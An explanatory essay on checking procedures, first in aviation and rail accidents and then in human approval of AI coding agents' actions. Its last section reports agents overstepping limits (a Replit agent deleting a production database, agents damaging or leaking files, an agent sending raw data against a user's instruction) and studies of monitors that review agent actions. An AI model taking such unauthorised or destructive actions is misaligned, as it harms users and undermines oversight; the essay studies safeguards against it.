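Cardosi and Lennertz studied 85 pilot reports of straying from a clearance that mentioned datalink. Several crews had loaded a new route without realising that it no longer included the departure. Another crew saw "cleared as filed", missed the change of departure on the next page and flew the wrong departure. These errors were especially common when text revisions were new, but they became less common over time.

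One crew loaded a route revision into the computer and compared it with a printout, but did not notice that it deleted two waypoints. When the aircraft correctly turned towards the next remaining waypoint, the pilots steered back to the old course and rebuilt the old route. The controller had needed the turn because of other traffic.

The US ground system adds "load new route" to revised clearances for flights already under way, to make changes more obvious. One pilot complained that these words too often came with a route identical to the one already filed. If that happens often, crews may learn to ignore the words, as computer users learn to ignore harmless warnings. Cardosi and Lennertz found no data on how often pilots receive these unchanged routes, or how often they make loading errors in US airspace.

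### Two pilots read before either one speaks

When a controller gives a clearance by voice, both pilots hear it at the same time, and each can form an independent idea of what it means. To preserve that independence with text messages, ICAO's datalink manual calls for each pilot to read a message individually before either responds or acts. For complex or conditional clearances, it calls for both to read silently before any discussion. If one pilot reads the message aloud, the other may look at the display and see what they just heard instead of what is written there.

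The rule therefore forbids speaking at the point where a checklist requires it. Speaking before both pilots have read the message would give away the answer, much as the visible clicks did for students checking their own work in Masuda and colleagues' experiment. Once both have read it, they compare their understanding aloud.

At first, few airlines seem to have taught both pilots to read each message silently. In a 2015 review of seven airlines' procedures, Cardosi and Lennertz found that one required silent reading, two had one pilot read the message aloud for the other to verify, and four specified no procedure. They accept that crews flying over land, where messages come faster, may not have time for both pilots to read every message silently. But they insist that both pilots independently understand any clearance that changes the aircraft's path before acting on it.

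Nobody knows how many errors the rule prevents. It can't prevent them all, because two pilots may expect the same thing. In a report from 1999, both pilots read a printed clearance but missed the time when the climb was to start, and the aircraft climbed almost half an hour early, which the pilots blamed on fatigue.

Display design affects whether pilots read the whole message. Some displays offer the accept button only after the crew has opened every page, while others let pilots accept from the first page. ICAO advises crews to read the route in the flight computer before comparing it with their written record of the clearance. A pilot who reads the clearance first already expects a particular route when he checks the computer.

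### The aircraft sends its route

Silent reading helps the crew, but the controller still sees only a WILCO. Controllers in the North Atlantic therefore send another message, CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE. The pilots select the standard reply, which sends the active route from the flight computer. Software on the ground compares this with the assigned route and alerts the controller if they differ. If the pilots type a reply themselves, the software can't read it and the comparison fails. Aircraft can also report their next two waypoints automatically, which allows a similar check.

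A read-back can't reveal some mistakes, such as a wrongly entered waypoint. The cockpit display may also hide the error, because some displays shorten 58°30' north to "N58", the same label as for 58° north, which is 30 nautical miles away. The pilots have to open the full coordinates to see the difference.

ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2023 001* lists these automatic checks among the advances that made a separate clearance for the ocean crossing unnecessary. Gander, a Canadian control centre for part of the North Atlantic, stopped issuing that clearance in December 2024 and began sending route changes by text. About five minutes after a crew replied WILCO, Gander would ask the aircraft for its loaded route. Some crews replied WILCO before loading the new route, so the aircraft's computer sent the old one and set off an alert. OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks* explains that these alerts don't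 necessarily mean aircraft have come too close, but they distract controllers and take time to clear.

The alerts were a nuisance, but they were accurate. Minutes after replying WILCO ("will comply"), these crews still had the old route in the computer, and the reply alone would not have shown that.

According to NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, Gander reported 475 lateral errors in 2025, up 71% on the year before. The FAA notice describes confusion among crews, but the messages were partly at fault. Shieff says some of the new routes ended at a waypoint that did not connect to the rest of the flight plan, so crews had to join the two by hand. Gander went back to giving route changes by voice in May 2025 and returned to text on July 2, 2026, after the fault was fixed. Gander had dropped the oceanic clearance at the same time as it began sending route changes by text, so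 its figures don't isolate the effect of text.

ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) counts 661 reported events across the North Atlantic in 2025, up from 478 in 2024, and attributes the increase mainly to the removal of the oceanic clearance. Among events that carried a risk of collision, the most common crew error was failing to act on a text message or acting on it wrongly.

Crews who followed or were about to follow the flight plan instead of the clearance contributed to 39% of all events. In 90% of those cases, a controller stepped in before the aircraft left its cleared route. That leaves about 26 deviations in roughly 1.6 million flights, or one in about 60,000. ICAO credits both the route query and the waypoint reports with helping to prevent deviations. En route controllers on the FAA's tapes corrected a similar share of wrong read-backs, 89%, but the 90% figure includes mistakes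 that pilots could have made after a perfect read-back.

For routes, then, comparing what the aircraft is set to do can largely replace comparing words. This works best when the crew enters its plan well before acting on it, which gives the controller time to step in. Early climbs are harder to prevent this way. Lennertz and colleagues noted in 2019 that flight computers could not store a conditional climb and carry it out later, so the ground system had no stored climb to check. In ICAO's example, the controller had no sign of trouble until the aircraft started to climb.

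As with a read-back, a match does not show that the controller assigned the right route.

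## Accident investigations: correct words without a correct check

After a crash, investigators can often use the voice recording, flight data and wreckage to compare what the crew said with how the aircraft was set. They have found crews who gave the correct checklist response for an item that was set wrongly, and crews who read back an instruction correctly and then did something else.

### Checklist answers that did not match the aircraft

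The first officer who answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" with the flaps up was on Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727 that crashed on take-off from Dallas/Fort Worth on August 31, 1988. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. In its 1989 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed poor cockpit discipline and a take-off warning that failed to sound. During a long taxi, the pilots had chatted at length with a flight attendant about things unrelated to the flight.

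The first officer answered with values, as the FAA prefers, but he could say "fifteen" without looking because it was the setting the crew meant to use. An effective check would have required him, or the second officer who read out the item, to look at the gauges.

Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, stalled just after leaving the runway at Madrid on August 20, 2008, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. Spain's civil aviation accident commission found that the crew had not extended the flaps or the slats, the panels on the wing's leading edge. The take-off warning did not sound here either, but the crew had several chances to catch the mistake. They had already taxied out once and gone back because of an overheating temperature probe, so they were late and preparing to leave for the second time.

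The flaps were the last item on the checklist that follows engine start. Before the crew reached that item, the captain told the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they did not go back to it. They missed another chance to check the flaps while taxiing. Just before take-off, the first officer ran through the final items and gave the flap setting as "eleven", which was the planned value but could not have been what the instruments showed. The commission concluded that this was not a real check of the instruments.

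The interruption and the recited answer need different remedies. After an interruption, a crew can go back to the start of the list instead of trying to remember where they stopped. For the final items, the first officer needed to read the number from the indicator instead of reciting it from the plan. Pointing at the indicator would have made that more likely.

Air Florida flight 90, a Boeing 737, took off from Washington National Airport in snow on January 13, 1982, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The accident killed 78 people, four of them in vehicles on the bridge. Before takeoff, when one pilot read out "anti-ice", the other answered "off". This was true, but in that weather the engine anti-ice should have been on. Ice blocked the engines' pressure probes, so the gauges showed much more thrust than the engines were producing.

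Pointing at the switch and calling out its position would not have helped, because "off" correctly described that position. "Off" was also the right setting on most days for an airline based in Miami, and the NTSB noted that the pilots had little experience flying jets in winter. To catch the mistake, they had to compare the switch's setting with the weather. A checklist could prompt this by having pilots decide whether conditions require anti-ice before they report how the switch is set.

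The first officer noticed something odd as the aircraft accelerated and said "that's not right". The captain told him it was right and continued the take-off. The NTSB listed the captain's failure to abandon the take-off at that point as one of the causes.

Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed in Detroit on August 16, 1987, killing 156 people, two of them on the ground. One child on board survived. The aircraft was another MD-82 with its flaps and slats retracted, and again the take-off warning did not sound. The NTSB found that this crew had not run the taxi checklist, which included the flaps, rather than reciting a false answer to it.

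For a check to work in Detroit, somebody would first have had to notice that the checklist had been skipped. Berman's observations suggest that a skipped checklist is easier to notice than a false answer, because both pilots expect to hear the list at about that point. In the Delta cockpit, everybody had heard the flaps item completed, so nobody had a reason to go back to it.

### Route clearance at Tenerife

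On March 27, 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. Spanish investigators concluded that the KLM captain had taken off without clearance.

The controller had just given KLM a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly after take-off but does not permit them to take off. The first officer read it back and added that they were "now at take-off". By then the captain had started to move the aircraft. The controller seems to have thought that KLM was waiting in position. He answered "OK", paused, and told the crew to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard little clearly after the "OK".

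The read-back confirmed the route, but the two sides disagreed about whether KLM had take-off clearance. The only clue was the words the first officer had added. An effective check would have required the controller to respond specifically to those words, for example by telling KLM to hold position because it did not have take-off clearance. Controllers and pilots have since reserved "take-off" for giving or cancelling that clearance, and say "departure" at other times.

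The KLM flight engineer had heard part of the exchange with the Pan Am aircraft and asked whether it was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, although he could not see far enough in the fog to know and nobody had reported the runway clear.

### Haneda, January 2024

Almost 47 years later, a Japan Coast Guard crew at Tokyo's Haneda airport also acted on a permission nobody had given them. On January 2, 2024, they were due to fly earthquake relief supplies to Niigata in a Dash 8, a twin-propeller aircraft. They stopped on runway 34R, where a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit them as it landed. Five of the six people in the Dash 8 died, while all 379 people on the Airbus got out.

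The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) published a timed transcript in the JTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), from which these events come.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the crew that they are "number one" and should taxi to holding point C5 |
| 17:45:18 | The first officer reads this back correctly |
| 17:45:21 | The captain repeats "Number one", then "C5", and both pilots agree that there is no problem |
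| 17:45:25 | The captain asks for the checklist that crews run after receiving permission to enter the runway |
| 17:46:13 | The Dash 8 passes the holding point |
| 17:46:46 | It lines up on the runway |
| 17:47:27 | The Airbus hits it |

A holding point is where an aircraft stops before the runway. The captain remembered the controller telling him to "line up and wait", which would have allowed him past that point and onto the runway. He also remembered repeating those words with the first officer and later receiving take-off clearance. But the recordings contain no exchange between the crew and the tower after the first officer's correct read-back.

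The controller had said "number one" to mean that the Dash 8 was first in the departure order. Other aircraft were ahead of it on the taxiway, and the captain assumed that the controller had given the relief flight priority. The crew were also in a hurry. They did not know about the Airbus, because the controller had cleared it to land just before they joined his frequency.

The JTSB was still investigating the collision when it published its second progress report in December 2025. It was now also analysing the mismatch between the first officer's read-back and the checklist he then ran. Other points under analysis included the captain's fatigue, his not having flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days, and the lack of a rule at the coast guard's base against unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight. The JTSB also thought the pilots might not have confirmed with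 each other that the final approach was clear.

The JTSB considers it highly probable that both pilots took the instruction as permission to enter the runway. Jiji Press (2025) quotes Hiroshi Sugie, a former Japan Airlines captain, who suggests that the first officer may have deferred to his captain. The first officer did agree at once that there was no problem, but if he also believed they had permission, he had no objection to hold back.

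The same crew had made fuller checks earlier in the taxi. Before runway 34L, the first officer read back the instruction to "hold short" of it, the captain repeated it, and they later confirmed it with each other. While they were crossing runway 04, the first officer called out that the final approach and the runway were clear. At C5, the captain repeated only "C5" and "Number one", which fitted both the real instruction and his mistaken understanding of it. Saying "hold short of runway 34R" would have contradicted what he believed.

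An effective check at the holding point would also have included looking along the approach. The Airbus was then between 1,000 and 500 feet up, so the pilots might have seen its lights. The captain said he had looked left and right before entering the runway.

The captain remembered receiving permission, so asking him whether he had it would not have helped. The crew needed to check against something other than their memory, for example by asking the tower. A row of red lights across the taxiway, called a stop bar, might also have made them question their understanding, but it was out of operation.

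The controller had little reason to suspect a misunderstanding, because he had heard a correct read-back and seen the Dash 8 turn towards C5 as instructed. Seven seconds after the aircraft passed the holding point, a warning appeared on a screen in the tower and stayed there until after the collision. He did not notice the warning, which made no sound, and controllers had no rules or training on how to respond to it.

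Another controller, at the approach control facility, saw on his display that the Dash 8 was on the runway. He assumed that the Airbus would abandon its landing, and contacted the tower 13 seconds before the collision. The JTSB describes the call as an inquiry about the Airbus, so he may not have mentioned the Dash 8. The tower controller then watched the Airbus. Asking "Is there an aircraft on 34R?" would have been a better check, though even that might have come too late.

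### The right words at the wrong runway

A crew can also understand an instruction correctly but be mistaken about where they are. This seems to have happened to the crew of a Flexjet business jet at Chicago Midway on February 25, 2025. The ground controller told them to turn left onto runway 04L, cross runway 31L and hold short of runway 31C. The crew first read this back incorrectly. The controller immediately repeated it and got a correct read-back.

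According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the jet then crossed 31C as a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 was about to land there. The 737's first officer saw that the jet was not stopping and called for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The 737 passed less than 200 feet behind the jet, and nobody was hurt.

The Flexjet captain had mistaken 31C for 31L. The crew had already crossed 31L without recognising it as a runway, because it looked about as wide as a taxiway and came immediately after their turn. The sun was also in their eyes on the right. They looked both ways before entering 31C but did not see the 737. As they approached the line, the controller told them again to hold short, but nobody acknowledged.

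On the FAA's tapes, this exchange would have counted as an error that the controller caught. The error that mattered came afterwards, so the read-back could not have revealed it. To catch it, the pilots had to identify the runway in front of them before crossing the line. There were signs on both sides of 31C, so one pilot could have pointed at a sign and called out the number for the other to compare with the clearance. If they had only pointed at the runway and called it clear, they would not have noticed that it was the wrong one.

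A controller can also forget a clearance after a correct exchange. Cooper (2026), in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*, describes a near-collision on June 20, 2026, in which a false warning light slowed one aircraft's take-off and a controller forgot which aircraft he had cleared. A read-back confirms a clearance only at the moment the pilot repeats it. To remember the clearance a minute later, the controller needs a written note or a display, and he must check it before clearing anyone else to use the runway.

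### Three confirmations at Okayama

Early on April 27, 2006, a freight train passed a stop signal at Okayama station, in western Japan, and ran about 500 metres beyond it while another train was still leaving the station. The driver was 57 and had almost 28 years' experience. He did not realise what he had done until a station employee told him.

Because of construction work, the normal signals were out of use and a temporary signal had replaced them. A protection system that brakes trains at stop signals was still treating the normal signal as if it were red. To pass it, drivers had to stop, check that the temporary signal showed proceed, and switch the system off for a short distance. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission (2007), a predecessor of the JTSB, describes how the driver's depot taught him to do this:

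1. Confirm the proceed signal, then press a button to silence the alarm.
2. Confirm the signal again, then switch off the protection system.
3. Confirm it a third time, then start the train.

The company's written rules required drivers to confirm the signal but did not say how many times. The driver stopped about 50 metres from the signal, where he could have seen it clearly. He remembered checking his instruments to make sure the system was off and the brakes had released, but did not remember checking the signal. He then passed it at about 13 km/h.

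The driver had driven past this temporary signal twice before, and it had shown proceed both times. The commission concluded that he had probably assumed it would do so again. He told investigators that he might also have been preoccupied with operating the equipment. An action usually takes thousands of repetitions to become automatic, so after only two passes, expectation seems a better explanation for his assumption than habit. However, the commission suggested that he might have become careless after about 18 months of driving alone for the company.

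He had also found a shortcut. Switching off the system silenced the alarm, so he did not press the button, which was the action that should have followed the first confirmation. This may be a weakness of attaching a check to a task, because people who find a quicker way to do the task can skip the check as well.

The three confirmations were not independent checks, because the same driver made them all with the same expectation. One would have been enough if he had needed information from the signal to continue. For example, he could have been required to radio the signal's state to the station before switching off the protection system. The staff there knew they had set the signal to stop, and could have corrected him if he had reported "proceed".

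A worker beside the track reported that the train had entered the station, although he could not see the signal and only thought it had changed quickly. The person who took his call asked whether the train had really come in, and he said it had. A colleague who overheard them noticed the mistake because he knew that nobody had yet reported the previous train's departure. He radioed the driver several times until the driver heard him and stopped.

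### A correct call at Hizen-Ryuo

Pointing and calling correctly does not protect a driver if the signal changes afterwards. On May 22, 2015, an express driver on the Japanese island of Kyushu correctly confirmed a proceed signal aloud as he approached Hizen-Ryuo station. He then heard a bang and braked in an emergency, and the front of his train stopped just past the signal.

According to the JTSB's report on Hizen-Ryuo (2016), the dispatcher asked the driver where he was. The driver read "49 kilometres 0 metres" from a cab display that he knew was only approximate, and the dispatcher repeated it. They agreed on the number, but the driver thought he had passed the signal and was already inside the station, while the dispatcher thought the train was still some way short of it.

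While the driver was inspecting the track and the train, the dispatchers arranged for an oncoming express to pass him at Hizen-Ryuo. They set the signal to stop and set the points for the other track. They then told him to continue, expecting him to stop at the signal. But he had already passed it, so he had no reason to look for it. His train turned onto the track that the other express was about to use, and he braked when he felt the train swing left. The two trains stopped facing each other on the same track.

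A better position report would have prevented this. Company rules required the driver to say whether he was inside the station or between stations, but he gave only the distance, and the dispatcher did not ask for more. If the driver had said "I've stopped just past the entry signal", he would have immediately corrected the dispatcher's mistaken belief about where the train was.

A read-back could also have revealed the misunderstanding. The dispatcher recalled telling the driver that he was setting the signal back to stop and that the driver should take a radio or mobile phone with him. The driver answered only that he would take his phone. If the dispatcher had insisted on a reply about the signal, the driver might have pointed out that it was behind him.

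Pointing-and-calling was more useful to the driver of the other express. As he came in, he had watched the platform for the place to stop and paid little attention to the track ahead. After stopping, he pointed at the departure signal, began to call out "departure, stop", and only then noticed the train in front of him. This is one driver's recollection, but it fits the laboratory finding that pointing directs the eyes. It also shows that it can be useful to point at something farther away than the task at hand.

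Neither of the two Japanese drivers who entered a station against a stop signal had pointed at a red signal and called it green. Such errors may be rare, but they would also be hard to confirm. A driver alone in a cab has no colleague to report what he called, and if he mistook red for green, he will remember calling the right colour.

### Accidents that did not happen

Like the incident reports that Cardosi and colleagues studied, accident reports can't show how often a procedure fails, because they leave out nearly all the occasions when it worked. Suppose crews forget the flaps on one flight in 10,000, the checklist catches 99% of those mistakes, and the take-off warning catches 99% of the rest. In 100 million flights, crews would forget the flaps 10,000 times. The checklist would catch 9,900 of these mistakes and the warning 99, leaving one take-off without flaps. If that flight crashed,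 investigators would report that the checklist had failed, but their report would leave out the 9,900 flights on which it had worked.

In all three accidents with retracted flaps, the take-off warning also failed. When the warning works, a crew who recite "fifteen" with the flaps up usually stop, set the flaps and try again. The company may receive an internal report, but the public is unlikely to hear about it. These three crashes therefore can't show whether reciting a checklist without checking is more dangerous than forgetting it.

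Investigators also have to infer what people were paying attention to, and survivors' memories may be missing or wrong. The Okayama driver could not remember checking the signal, and the Haneda captain remembered a clearance that nobody had given him.

Knowing the outcome makes it easy to name the check that would have prevented an accident, but harder to judge whether that check is worth adding. A crew who read every runway sign aloud might have avoided the incident at Midway, but they would also have one more phrase to say at every runway, and might eventually recite it without looking. To judge the benefit, an airline would have to count the mistakes the extra check caught on ordinary flights, including those that crews corrected without telling anyone. When a call makes a driver look up and stop in time, there is usually nothing to investigate. The second driver at Hizen-Ryuo appears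 in a report only because two trains had already ended up on the same track.

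## Asking a human approver to restate an AI agent's action

People usually approve an AI agent's actions with a click. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. A restatement requirement would make that person say or type what an action will do before it can run. This can help only if people are approving harmful actions without thinking and the approval prompt includes enough information for them to recognise the harm.

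### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If 97% of them were safe, a careful user could also approve 97%.

Anthropic tested how people respond to a clearly unsafe command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

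The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who click fastest also see the most prompts, which could explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the refusal rate would have to be several times higher in real work for the click to be a reliable check.

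Other researchers have found higher rates in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the overreach was also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these people allowed. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

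Interrupting people more forcefully helps somewhat. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with agents that were deceiving them. Only 8.6% noticed a risk when they saw a disclaimer at the start, compared with 25% when an alert stopped the work until they acknowledged it. Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

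### What the prompt leaves out

Many approval prompts show the command but not what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could allow this. Skipped or poorly informed review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). Like accident reports, these can't show how often prompts fail.

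In one of their examples, an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program. If the project includes a malicious component, the same command can also read the user's private login key. A developer could correctly restate the action as "it compiles the project" and still lose the key.

The harm may also lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

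They tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
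| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals without anyone having to restate anything. Rearranging the facts lowered the rate from 33% to 24%, but that difference could be due to chance. A trial of restatement would have to give every group the same information, because otherwise the effect of the information could be mistaken for an effect of restating.

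### Four ways to ask

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete a test database called "orders" so that she can rebuild it. The agent has picked up the address of the live server and proposes to delete the production database of the same name, which holds customers' real orders. Wang and colleagues describe a similar real case from July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database after a loose configuration had given it write access during development work.

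One method is to have the developer type the name of what the agent is about to delete, which the software then checks. If the test and live servers both have a database called "orders", typing "orders" will match even when the agent is about to delete the wrong one, so the prompt has to ask for the server name instead. As with the dialogs for deleting a repository, the prompt must not show the answer beside the box. The developer may start typing "test" out of habit, but the check would still fail if the agent were on the live server.

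The prompt can ask the approver to choose the command's effect from several options, such as "deletes the test orders", "deletes customers' orders" and "empties a log". To mark the answer, the software has to determine what the command would do, for example by checking which server it reaches. If the software relied on the agent's description and that description was wrong, it would mark a wrong answer as correct. Approvers may also learn where the right option usually appears, or that it is usually the one about tests. Shuffling the options prevents only the first.

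The developer could be asked to explain the consequence of the command. She might write, "This clears the test orders so I can start again." Her mistake is now on the screen, but somebody has to notice it. A colleague could compare her sentence with the command, as a controller compares a read-back with the clearance. Amazon has used people in a similar role, putting changes to about 335 critical systems through two-person review for 90 days, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). A second AI model would be cheaper than a colleague but may accept a vague answer. The developer could also answer by rote with "It deletes the orders database", which only rewords the command.

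The approver can be asked to predict the result before seeing the agent's proposal. For example, a developer says she expects about 200 records to be deleted from the test server. The software then shows that the command would delete four million records from the live server. Like the independent double check that Masuda and colleagues tested, this fails if she gives the same answer every time or doesn't know what to expect.

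Making people commit to a judgement first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews research on slowing people down before they accept an AI's advice. Withholding the advice until people had made their own judgement reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did, but three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

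Students have tried versions of all four methods on AI-written code. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024), 82 students had to work through the code in one of several ways before they could use it, then wrote similar programs without AI. Students who saw the code straight away scored an average of 31.5% on the later programs. Those who first answered multiple-choice questions about each next step averaged 58.3%, and those who predicted the values of variables averaged 54.1%. The groups had only 10 or 11 students each, and neither difference was statistically significant.

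Retyping the code took students 1,033 seconds, compared with 596 for those who just received it, and some students found retyping tedious. In a follow-up with 42 students and harder questions, prediction combined with explanation took almost three times as long as plain use, and none of the methods had a significant effect on later scores. This evidence only weakly supports choosing and predicting over retyping, and the students were learning to program rather than deciding whether to stop an action.

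### The closest experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether restating an agent's action makes people more likely to refuse a dangerous one. In the closest experiment, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), people had to explain AI-written code before they could add it to their program.

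The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of short coding courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web application for scheduling classes. One group worked without AI, one used it freely, and one had to pass an "Explanation Gate" whenever the AI produced a block of code. Participants in that last group had to explain in a window how the code worked, and a model from a different company graded the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 3 required them to explain both what the code did and why it worked. Anyone who scored lower got guiding questions and had to try again.

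Afterwards, the experimenter switched off the AI and planted a bug in each program. Of the 26 people who had explained their code, 16 (61.5%) fixed the bug within half an hour. So did 18 of the 26 who had worked without AI (69.2%), but only 6 of the 26 who had used it freely (23.1%). The group that explained its code took longer to build the application, 64.6 minutes instead of 48.2.

The people who explained their code clearly understood it better later, though Sankaranarayanan accepts that the delay itself may have contributed. Nobody in the experiment had to reject harmful code, so the experiment can't show whether explaining code makes people notice danger.

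People needed 2.4 attempts on average to get past the gate, and 62% of the answers the grader rejected only repeated the prompt or the names of variables. A form that accepts any text would have let those answers through.

Some programmers want similar checks. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects their proposals, including an agent that quizzes developers about new code and stops them from saving it to the project until they can explain it. These are recommendations without measured results.

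### A hundred questions a day, or three

The cost depends mostly on how often the agent asks. The table applies assumed times to the developer in the example.

| Answer | Assumed time | At 100 prompts a day | At 3 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Retype the target | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 minute |
| Choose the effect | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
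| Predict the result | 60 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Explain the consequence | 120 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 minutes |

The time for a click comes from Yan, whose participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts. The time for an explanation is based on Sankaranarayanan, whose participants spent a median of 14.2 minutes on explanations and met the gate 6.6 times on average. The other three figures are guesses.

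Whether the time is well spent depends on the loss it might prevent. An extra question pays for itself if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is disastrous, *r* is how much the question raises the chance that the person refuses it, *L* is the loss in working hours, and *t* is the extra time the question takes.

If deleting the production database would lose the company 400 working hours, and the agent proposes something this bad once in 10,000 actions, or every 100 days at 100 prompts a day, then each prompt carries an expected loss of 144 seconds. A written explanation takes 112 seconds longer than a click, so it saves time overall only if it raises the refusal rate for such actions by at least 78 percentage points, for example from 14% to 92%. Retyping the target takes 12 seconds longer than a click, so it would need to raise the rate by about eight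 points.

Suppose a filter picks out three actions a day for the developer to approve, and the disastrous one is always among them. The expected loss per prompt is then 80 minutes, and requiring a written explanation saves time overall if it raises the refusal rate by just over two percentage points. No real filter is that good, but even one that missed half of the disasters would leave a strong case for requiring the explanation.

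Backups change the result more than the choice of question does. If the company could restore the database in four hours, the expected loss would be 48 seconds per prompt, at three prompts a day. A two-minute explanation would take more time than it saved, even if it worked every time. The company would do better to spend the money on making sure the backup works.

### The case for leaving it to an automated reviewer

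To address careless approval, Claude Code's "auto mode" stops asking people to approve actions and instead has an AI model review the agent's riskier actions and block those it judges dangerous. The model blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. It did as well late in a session as early on.

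These figures imply that adding the person's click to the automated review would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, where they were most needed. Even if restating an action quadrupled their refusal rate, to about 54%, they would still have done much worse than the software and taken far longer.

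The automated reviewer is also hard to persuade. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanation of its actions, so it never sees claims such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier". It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

Hossain and colleagues provide some independent support. Their monitor, which traces where each file's contents came from, detected 107 of 120 violations, also 89%. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 attacks instead of 52, but it completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

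This is a strong case against asking people to approve everything, but a weaker one for never asking them, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real mistakes can be less obvious. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

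The user knows better than any reviewer whether they agreed. Wang and colleagues argue that the instructions lack some of the information needed to judge an action, so even a perfect model could not infer it. They also note that in April 2026 none of the 21 systems they studied relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode, which does this, has since become the default for most Claude Code users, so their observation is no longer evidence that companies consider such checks unworkable. The argument about missing information still holds.

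If so, the question should be about what the person intended. The automated reviewer can already tell the developer that the command deletes a live database, but it lacks information about whether she meant the live one. Her answer to "Which server did you want to empty?" would provide that information in a way that a click on "allow" would not. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

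### Choosing when to ask

A simple rule is to ask about actions that nobody can undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, uses a model to assess whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and requests approval if the assessment is uncertain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

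Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when an agent should ask its user to confirm a step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, and an early mistake may spoil everything after it. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the sum of the time the user needs to confirm steps and the expected time to find the first mistake and redo the work. In a test with simulated agents, 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster with these checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred them.

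The model minimises time and assumes the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. For a production database, it would need a term for permanent loss. It also assumes that the steps a user has confirmed are correct, which is far too optimistic if people confirm them the way Anthropic's testers did.

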